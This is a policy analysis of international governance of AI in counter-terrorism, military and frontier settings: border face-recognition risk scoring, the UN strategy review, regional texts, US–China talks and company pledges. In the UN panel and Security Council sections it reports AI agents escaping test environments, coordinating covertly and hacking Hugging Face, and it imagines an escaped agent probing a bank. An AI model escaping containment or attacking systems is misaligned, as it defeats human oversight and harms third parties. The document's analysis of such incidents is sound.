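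The third step is to identify a legitimate goal. Finding terrorism suspects is one, but installing the cameras only to test them on real travellers is not. The rule is strict, but a force could get round it by calling its trial an operation. The fourth step is necessity. The force would have to explain what the cameras add to the passport desk, where officers already check names against lists. The cameras might, for instance, catch suspects travelling on false papers. The last step, proportionality, means choosing the least intrusive method that works and weighing the remaining harm against the benefit. The force might delete non-matching faces within seconds, for example, or scan only travellers whose documents look doubtful.

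The force would then turn to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), which has 24 questions, each about a different way the system could harm people. For each one, the project team scores the likelihood of the harm from 1 to 5 and its impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies:

risk score = likelihood × impact.

Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The force should accept only low risks and reduce all others to that level.

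One question is how likely inaccuracies are to harm people, such as through wrongful arrest. Suppose the software checks 20,000 travellers a day and wrongly matches one in 1,000. That produces 20 false alarms a day, or 600 a month. If three people on the watch list cross in a month and the cameras detect all of them, only about one alarm in 200 is correct. Even if officers clear 99 per cent of the false alarms on the spot by checking documents, they would still detain about six innocent people a month.

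A single traveller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongfully detained, which the team could fairly call very unlikely, but wrongful detentions are almost certain every month across the crossing as a whole. The team must also decide whether a wrongful detention is a moderate harm, from which recovery is fairly easy, or a severe one.

| Likelihood counted | Detention rated moderate (3) | Detention rated severe (4) |
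|---|---|---|
| Per traveller (1) | 3, low | 4, medium |
| Per month at the crossing (5) | 15, extreme | 20, extreme |

The top left answer would let the force go ahead, while the bottom row calls for urgent action, which could include redesigning or abandoning the system. The questionnaire's definitions favour counting across the whole crossing, since they refer to events that happen frequently or in the normal course of things, but the team running the project decides.

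The scoring also means that greater accuracy can never make a severe harm a low risk, which its designers may not have intended. Suppose the force tightens the match setting until only one traveller in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, which would also make it miss more real suspects. Wrongful detentions would fall to about seven a year. Even if the team gave them the lowest likelihood score, a severe harm would still score 4, which is medium. The force would have to make detentions milder, for instance by limiting them to a few minutes in a private room, or give up the cameras. A team under pressure to deliver might instead rate the harm as moderate.

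Other provisions of the toolkit would also improve the project. Officers should be able to overrule the software, travellers should know that the cameras are there, and anyone wrongly stopped should be able to complain and obtain redress. But the force decides how exact a match must be, how long to keep the images and how long officers may hold someone. An outside audit is only one of several possible responses to a risk. The completed questionnaire goes to a "risk owner" who also works for the agency, and UNICRI stresses that national authorities "retain full autonomy", so a force could rate the risk from its cameras as extreme and still use them.

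The watch list may do more damage than the software. If a government has put journalists on it, more accurate cameras will identify more of them. That would plainly violate the lawfulness principle, which includes international human rights, but a border force is unlikely to challenge a list its own ministry supplied.

### AI in the ninth review of the UN strategy

In 2026, the General Assembly had a chance to set standards for states' own use of AI during its ninth review of the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. It adopted the strategy in 2006 and reviews it every two or three years. Several governments arrived willing to negotiate on new technology. They proposed changes to nearly all of the strategy's 180 paragraphs and 30 new ones, according to Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review*. The two diplomats leading the talks, from Finland and Morocco, had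 started months later than their predecessors and could not bring the proposals together.

On 8 June the United States circulated its own shorter draft. Saul writes in *A House Divided* (2026) that this draft kept and in places expanded the provisions on AI, biometrics, watch lists and passenger data, but removed important references to privacy and surveillance. The draft also cut references to Saul's own post as UN special rapporteur, so Saul has a stake in the matter. The proposal won almost no support, even from the United States' usual allies.

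The two diplomats returned to the 2023 text and removed only two paragraphs about COVID-19. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records that the Assembly adopted it on 1 July by 140 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. Japan abstained by mistake. Every earlier review had passed by consensus.

The resolution asks states to consider measures against terrorists' use of AI, 3D printing and drones. It adds no safeguards for states' own use of AI, and it keeps the 2023 review's call for them to use more of it. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered in the debate, said that states should use emerging technologies responsibly and in line with human rights, but the statement is not binding. Saul considers it an achievement that the existing human rights language survived. This was probably the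 best result available, given that the alternative was a text with more surveillance and fewer limits, but the next review is not due until 2029.

### Can guidance prevent misuse?

In March 2026, before the review, staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch set out the human rights case in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*. They wanted the UN to tell states, in the strategy, to refrain from using AI that breaks human rights law and to assess the risks before and during use. They worried most that security agencies are often exempt from the laws that would otherwise restrain them. They cited a study of 14 African countries, seven of which limited their data protection laws for national security. EU law also has exemptions.

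They also criticised the UN's own technical help. Its Office of Counter-Terrorism leads a programme that offers governments goTravel, software for analysing airline passengers' data. The current version apparently contains no AI, but the UN has indicated that the next may. The programme has no human rights oversight of its own and relies on each country to give redress to people it harms. In Azerbaijan, UN staff gave legal advice and helped open a passenger information centre in 2022. Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists.

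The critics acknowledge that goTravel was not operating in Azerbaijan and did not directly enable those arrests, so the case is weak evidence that UN software causes repression. It is better evidence that the UN was willing to help build a surveillance system for a government with a record of jailing people who criticize it. Human rights assessments are still not standard practice in the UN's counter-terrorism work. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues argue that this is partly because money and influence go to bodies with an incentive to expand their assistance and give less weight to its risks.

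Privacy International told a UN consultation that governments should not even design AI for counter-terrorism until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law, and that some risks cannot be reduced enough. The toolkit, by contrast, assumes that agencies will use AI and helps them manage the consequences.

The agencies reply that police already use AI, so refusing to help would leave them with worse systems and less idea of how to control them. Christophe Monier, who represents the UN Secretary-General on UNICRI's board, said at the December 2025 event that "effective operational use is responsible use". This is largely right for honest mistakes. Six hundred false alarms a month waste officers' time and violate travellers' privacy, so a competent force has its own reason to reduce them. Guterres made a related argument in June 2026, warning that heavy-handed counter-terrorism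 can feed radicalisation (Xinhua, *UN chief stresses prevention, cooperation in global counter-terrorism efforts*, 2026).

The reply fails for a government that wants to track its opponents, because training makes that government better at tracking them. There is also little public evidence on how much the guidance helps honest forces. Agencies in the 13 states in the training programmes could provide some by publishing how many systems they changed or abandoned after completing the questionnaire, which would not reveal anything about an investigation.

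The UN supplies the goTravel software, so it has more influence over it than over a system that a police force buys for itself. The UN could require an independent assessment before installing goTravel and withdraw its support if a government used the software against journalists. The critics asked for rules on suspending such assistance. A government might then turn to one of several private companies that already offer border software for scoring travellers' risk, but it would lose the UN's money, training and approval.

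## Regional bodies: Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas

Regional organisations have adopted many texts on AI and security, but no regional body inspects how a military uses AI. The two texts with the most legal force, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, exempt defence.

| Body | Main text | Legal force | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO (32 states) | Six principles of responsible use, 2021 | Political commitment | Each government, with advice from a review board |
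| European Union (27 states) | AI Act, 2024 | Binding law with fines | National regulators and the European Commission |
| Council of Europe (46 states) | AI convention, 2024 | Will bind states that ratify it | Each party, which reports to a conference of all parties |
| African Union (55 states) | Peace and Security Council decisions, 2024 and 2026 | Members must implement Council decisions, but these are mostly requests | The AU's staff and an advisory group |
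| ASEAN (11 states) | Defence ministers' joint statement, 2025 | None | Each defence ministry |
| Latin American and Caribbean states | Two declarations on autonomous weapons, 2023 | None | Their diplomats in UN talks |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (10 states) | Treaty on terrorism, separatism and extremism, 2001, which predates AI policy | Binding | An anti-terrorist office in Tashkent |
| OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (legislators from 57 states) | Resolution on AI and terrorism, 2024 | None | Its own committee on terrorism |

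### The defence exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only military systems, and national governments had defence and national security added. The exemption also covers private contractors. Because of the word "exclusively", software built for an army comes under the Act once a police force uses it. But an intelligence service that scans faces at a railway station is exempt, while police who do the same with the same cameras are not, so a government could avoid the rules by giving the work to the intelligence service.

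The Act is stricter on police than anything the UN has agreed. Since February 2025 it has banned software that predicts from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects in serious crimes. The border cameras in the INTERPOL and UNICRI example would fall outside this ban, because the Act's preamble excludes border control from its definition of public places. They would count as high-risk systems, but the duties for such systems do not apply yet.

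The Council of Europe's convention says that matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". For national security, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention", on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. A party may choose how to deal with private companies, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

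The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, including Canada, Israel and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no date for its entry into force there. It is therefore too early to look for any effect on what states do.

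### NATO's principles and its late certificate

In NATO's October 2021 AI strategy, members promised that military AI would be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, and that they would reduce unintended bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that somebody can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The list closely resembles the Pentagon's from the year before, so it required little change from the United States.

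A year later the alliance created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one person. According to NATO (2022), people who run AI projects inside NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles. National armies can choose to use the board's tools. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard, which would let a company or army show that a system met the principles. According to NATO (2023), the board began work on the standard in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. In the meantime, NATO's leaders have endorsed a plan to get new technology into their armed forces within 24 months.

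Herzog and Kunertova's *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that NATO has neither the capacity nor the mandate to enforce such standards. Their interviews with NATO officials suggest that the principles also serve to reassure software firms and young programmers who dislike working for the military. That may benefit NATO, but it doesn't require any army to change how it approves a strike.

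The wording of the commitment has also become weaker. In 2021 the members said their AI applications would be "in accordance with" the principles. In the digital strategy that NATO (2026) published in January, they agreed to speed up the use of AI "with consideration for" them. The strategy names several measures of progress, including gains in military effectiveness from AI, but none of them tracks whether systems follow the principles.

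NATO is much stricter about equipment that has to work together. Under the same strategy, the forces that members assign to the alliance's commander must meet NATO's technical standards, and NATO's guidance becomes mandatory for any country that joins the networks used in NATO-led operations. The alliance could likewise refuse to connect a targeting system that had not been certified. Such a rule would need test centres able to judge whether a system can be used in line with the principles, and NATO made having them an aim in 2024.

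### The African Union's unfinished common position

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 elected members and no vetoes, held its first meeting on AI in June 2024. In the African Union's *Communiqué* (2024), the Council asked the AU's staff for a study of AI and security, frameworks for using AI in military operations, an advisory group and a common African position. It separately told a legal expert to draft a position on how the law of armed conflict applies to AI.

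The advisory group now exists and has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. But the African Union's *Communiqué* (2026) shows that in April the Council was still urging the staff to finish the study and the common position. Until they do, African governments can't use the position in negotiations, including those on autonomous weapons. The AU has completed a similar document before, adopting a common position on international law in cyberspace in January 2024.

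Members have committed themselves to implementing the Council's decisions, as the Council recalled in another African Union *Communiqué* (2026) in August. So far it has hardly used this power to bind them on AI. It mostly instructs the AU's own staff, and it "encourages" or "urges" governments. It could, for instance, have required members to report which AI-enabled weapons they own.

In April the Council called for rules in line with "meaningful human control", which is closer to what treaty supporters want than the wording agreed in Geneva. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcome the Council's growing attention to risk but want it to look harder at autonomous weapons, algorithmic targeting and face recognition. Drones have already become the preferred weapon in several African conflicts. Dersso and Habu also warn that different parts of the AU are producing separate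 AI policies that may not fit together.

### Declarations in Asia and the Americas

ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement on military AI in February 2025, agreeing to share experience and encourage responsible use. They set no limits on weapons and created no procedure for checking on one another. ASEAN works by consensus, and its members disagree about how far to regulate military AI. The Philippines supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Singapore endorsed the non-binding American declaration.

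Latin American and Caribbean governments went further, though on a narrower subject. In February 2023 more than 30 of them met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community issued a similar declaration that September. Neither text is binding, and most of these governments had no such weapons to give up. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that led the case for a treaty in Geneva in November 2026. The declarations may have helped the region to act together, though those three might well have done so anyway.

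### Counter-terrorism networks and parliaments

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. Its Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure in Tashkent keeps a shared list of wanted people and helps members' security services work together. It seems to have published no standards for how members should use AI, but its officials took part in a conference in Saint Petersburg on terrorists' use of AI, which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism describes in *Legislative Regulation of Measures to Counter the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

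Unlike most of the other bodies, the Tashkent office has a binding treaty and a working exchange of data between security services, which makes the lack of standards more worrying. Human rights groups say that the treaty's definitions of terrorism, separatism and extremism can cover peaceful dissent. Better face recognition would help members find the people on their shared list.

The parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has written a model law on AI. By April 2025 it was also completing one on terrorists' use of robots and autonomous systems, which would cover developers as well as users. National parliaments may copy these texts but do not have to.

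The Parliamentary Assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is made up of legislators from Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2024) asked their governments to make it a crime to use AI for terrorism, set up independent regulators and require labels on AI-generated content. It also asked for more AI tools to detect terrorists, as long as these respect human rights. The assembly is separate from the governments that run the OSCE and cannot bind them.

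Delegates from fourteen parliamentary assemblies discussed the resolution in Rome that December, and UNOCT's *Fourth Parliamentary Policy Dialogue on Countering the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it among the best international practices. In Tallberg and colleagues' terms, this is still output rather than outcome, since there is no clear case of a government changing a law or a police practice because of the resolution.

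### Nearest things to a regional council

Few proposals exist for a standing regional council on AI and security, and none seems to include inspection powers. The closest to such a council is probably the African Centre of Excellence on AI, which the African Union's Peace and Security Council told AU staff to "explore" in April 2026. The centre would do research, coordinate policy, train officials and help the AU use AI in its peace and security work. The Peace and Security Council also encouraged a network of national AI centres.

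Morocco's foreign minister has called for African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, particularly against the manipulation of information, according to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. These would track hate speech and false stories during a crisis, not governments' misuse of AI.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean has a permanent observatory in San Marino, which publishes a daily digest on the misuse of AI. Governments have also held regional talks on military AI to prepare for the REAIM summits. UNIDIR (2026) notes that Kenya hosted the African talks in 2024 and 2025. allAfrica (2026) reported that AI governance was one of four subjects at the annual meeting of the AU and EU security committees in November 2026.

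These bodies do two of the five jobs an international body can do, pooling evidence and helping to write norms. A council that reviewed conduct would need at least the right to ask a government for records and publish the answer, but no region has proposed giving a council that right.

### Regions that do not make the technology

Neighbouring countries often face the same threats, and their police and armies may already share data. A dozen governments can also agree faster than the UN's 193 members. UNOCT's *Training to Strengthen Capacities of Parliamentarians* (2026) records an argument made by the Philippine legislator Maria Rachel Arenas at a training course in Manila in February 2026, that criminals exploit gaps between national laws by operating from the country with the weakest rules. Regional rules can close such gaps. Neighbours can also cooperate without help from chip makers. If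 an armed group in the Sahel flies cheap drones across three borders, the three governments can share radar data and warnings.

Frontier AI is very different. American and Chinese companies develop the most capable models, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. An inspectorate for Africa or Latin America would find few large training runs to inspect. It couldn't see how a foreign company had trained a model or stop that company from selling the model elsewhere. The Peace and Security Council itself has pointed to Africa's shortage of computing power, expertise and electricity.

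The EU can partly reach AI companies based elsewhere, because its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU market. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company can avoid these rules by leaving, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people. This pressure works much like the financial penalties that follow a FATF listing, although the Commission has had the power to fine too briefly for anyone to judge the results. The Act doesn't cover models used only for defence.

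Poorer regions have less to offer a supplier. The AU's Council supports industrial policies that would make companies transfer technology and disclose source code, but a company could more easily refuse one African government than the EU. African armies would have a better chance of getting what they ask for if they bought together. If twenty of them refused to buy any drone without a log that its owner could read, a manufacturer might well add one, though an army losing a war would probably buy the drone anyway.

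Latin America has used a treaty to win commitments from outside powers before. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons from the region, and all five recognised nuclear powers later joined a protocol promising to respect the ban and not to attack the treaty's members with nuclear weapons. The region could ban autonomous weapons and invite the major military powers to join a similar protocol. Those powers would probably hesitate, and violations would be harder to detect than nuclear ones.

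### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is a regional body with a long record of verification. In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina were rivals outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both secretly developed uranium enrichment, much of it under military governments. After civilian rule returned, the two presidents began visiting each other's enrichment plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC to check that they did.

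Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities. A commission with two members from each country oversees it. The inspectors use the same accounting method as the IAEA, which also inspects the plants under an agreement in force since 1994 and draws its own conclusions. A country could hide the diversion of nuclear material only by fooling both its neighbour's experts and the IAEA, or by cheating together with its neighbour.

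The system has also coped with secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its new Resende plant, to protect their design. After months of argument, Brazil and the agency agreed that part of the machines could stay behind screens while inspectors checked the pipes and measured the uranium going in and out. An army might accept something similar for targeting software, with inspectors reading the record of recommended and approved strikes but never seeing the model. This would be less reliable, though, because it is much easier to falsify a computer record than to hide uranium from inspectors who are measuring it.

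In more than thirty years the agency has reported no diversion of nuclear material, and it has survived periods when the two presidents openly disliked each other. Both governments had decided to end their rivalry before 1991, and the agency made that decision credible and harder to reverse. It still has gaps. Neither country has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access, and Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will need special rules because normal inspections would reveal military secrets.

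The arrangement works because each country had the technology, experts who understood the other's plants, and a strong desire to know what was inside them. Inspectors could weigh the material, and the IAEA could confirm the result to other countries. This fits Lippert's finding that agreements between rivals do better when a third party has a role. Two neighbours that bought the same targeting software could send officers to compare each other's logs with the strikes that took place, but neither could examine how the foreign supplier had built the system. The United States and China are the only two rivals that both have leading frontier AI developers and the experts to inspect them.

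## United Nations forums, US–China talks and company pledges

American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such data centres. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) takes these figures from the UN's telecommunication agency. The UN includes all those countries but has little influence over the United States and China, the two that matter most. Small groups can bring together the governments and companies that control frontier AI, but they exclude most of the people it affects and have so far promised little more than the UN has.

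| Forum | Who takes part | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs | Access to company data; any military subject |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, researchers, campaigners | Meets for up to two days a year | Power to negotiate; its own budget |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Debates AI, and could bind every state | Agreement among the five with vetoes |
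| US–China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Exchanges views and reports incidents | A published definition of an incident |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Promises outside testing and shared alerts | The US, China, Google and Meta; deadlines |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compares and runs tests of models | China; a legal right to test |

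### The Scientific Panel and its independence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how often AI agents escape from their test environments but cannot recommend a limit on such agents. It has no right to see a company's models or records.

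The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, since UN officials screened the candidates. The objection about authority seems weaker, because the panel has no authority and can include at most two members from any country.

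The panel's disclosure rules and funding are better reasons to worry about its independence. Members must disclose any interests that could bias them, but the resolution doesn't specify when a member should stand aside or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The UN supports the panel from existing resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. An AI developer could therefore help to pay for the body that assesses its products, though the UN would have to make the contribution public.

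The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. A critique in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

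A later brief from the panel, issued in September, is more reassuring because it suggests that the panel is not afraid of the leading companies. It describes how, in July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the case.

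The ban on military subjects became stricter during the negotiations. In the June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel. The July draft applied them to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The panel can study how a commercial agent breaks into a network, but not how an army might use that agent to break into one.

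### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue is a yearly forum where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI but do not negotiate. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary.

The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. A five-minute statement from each delegation would have taken nearly fourteen hours in total, and Camelli and de Mooij had warned beforehand that the meeting could become two days of scripted national speeches. Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI at the meeting, among other initiatives.

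The Dialogue still has some value. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that have no place in other international initiatives on AI governance. Officials from these countries can now question the panel's scientists directly, and governments without their own AI experts have few other ways to do that.

The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly can revise both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the two bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that this review could give them "more teeth". Member states can also propose a new resolution at any time.

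### AI at the Security Council

The Security Council could order every state to report AI accidents, as it ordered every state in 2001 to outlaw terrorist financing. So far it has only held debates on AI. Bruun and colleagues list formal meetings under the presidencies of Britain in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. Such meetings are easy to arrange because the decision to hold one is procedural, and the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

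France convened another on 23 September 2026, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The speakers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company had built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records what they wanted:

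- Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them.
- Delangue suggested making companies share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.
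- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

The executives know more about these systems than most diplomats do, but they also have commercial interests. Large companies can afford to comply with testing rules that might stop a smaller rival, and Hugging Face depends on the open models that Delangue urged the Council to favour. The executives' appearance in New York began to address a complaint Oweke had made shortly before the session, that companies had kept calling for governments to act together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN.

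On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Guterres told members that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, Xinhua reported. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group may be more useful than the debates because it can examine a single incident in detail.

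The day before, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. The one-year deadline is therefore a request from Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before it expires.

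### What governments want from the UN

The United States is willing to discuss AI at the UN but rejects international authority over it. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States was more supportive of UN work on AI two years earlier, when it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

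China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China also promotes open models, which its companies supply. This position wins support from countries that resent American dominance, and it has little downside for China as long as the UN has no power over Chinese developers.

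Russia also prefers national control. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports its envoy's view that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue must rest on consensus. Two months later, the General Assembly's economic committee adopted Russia's own AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Assembly is due to consider it in December.

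The Russian text supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The main dispute was over a paragraph that credits open-source software, open models and open data with strengthening countries' "digital sovereignty". Antipov (2026) explains the objections in *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН*. The United States said the paragraph favoured particular technologies, and Britain said the Assembly should not steer countries towards one approach. The European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan worried about reopening or duplicating the UN's existing work. China supported Russia. Governments had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote fifteen months earlier, so the agreement behind them is already weaker.

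European governments have gone furthest in asking for international rules. France's foreign minister compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and called for safeguards and a global governance system within the UN. Britain plans to seek a single set of safety standards when it leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 is a smaller forum than the UN and includes the United States and China, but not most developing countries.

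Developing countries do not share one position, as the abstentions on the Russian text suggest. Many of them care at least as much about access as about risk. In Bridgetown, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build and test AI on its own terms. It would be hard to win these countries' support for a safety agreement that offered them only restrictions. The IAEA had the same problem and responded by offering countries help with cancer treatment and pest control.

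### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

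The two governments published different texts, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference seems harmless because both texts describe the same talks and the same channel. A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident or specifies how soon one government must tell the other about one.

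If an AI agent escaped during testing by an American company and started probing a Chinese bank, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the White House might first want to know whether the agent had come from a company or an intelligence agency, and it might not want to admit the answer. Under the text, both governments are free to stay silent.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Even a good channel fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that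 in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might help with that problem.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

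The lack of a text matters because the three descriptions require different things, and being "involved" in a decision is much less than controlling it. Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 was much narrower, but both governments recorded it in writing. Their accounts of the meeting said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included a way to check compliance, though other governments can at least quote the earlier one.

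### The Paris Call and earlier company pledges

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its main promises are outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

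The phrase "where appropriate" gives companies wide discretion. A developer could submit its safest model for outside testing, withhold a more dangerous one and still claim to have kept its pledge. The alerts are more promising because another company can act on a warning within hours, while a test result may arrive after a model's release.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further than before. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. About a dozen companies had published policies of this kind by early 2025. Some had started before Seoul, but several had not, so the pledge probably changed what companies wrote down. Each company still sets its own limit, judges whether it has crossed that limit, and can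 rewrite its policy when a competitor moves ahead.

The Paris Call's advantage is that governments signed it alongside companies. Canada and France buy software and can pass laws, so they could refuse to buy models from a signatory that would not let outsiders test them. That would be the kind of penalty that made the Financial Action Task Force's lists effective. However, the six countries would need to act together, and their combined market is far smaller than the American one.

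### The network of AI institutes

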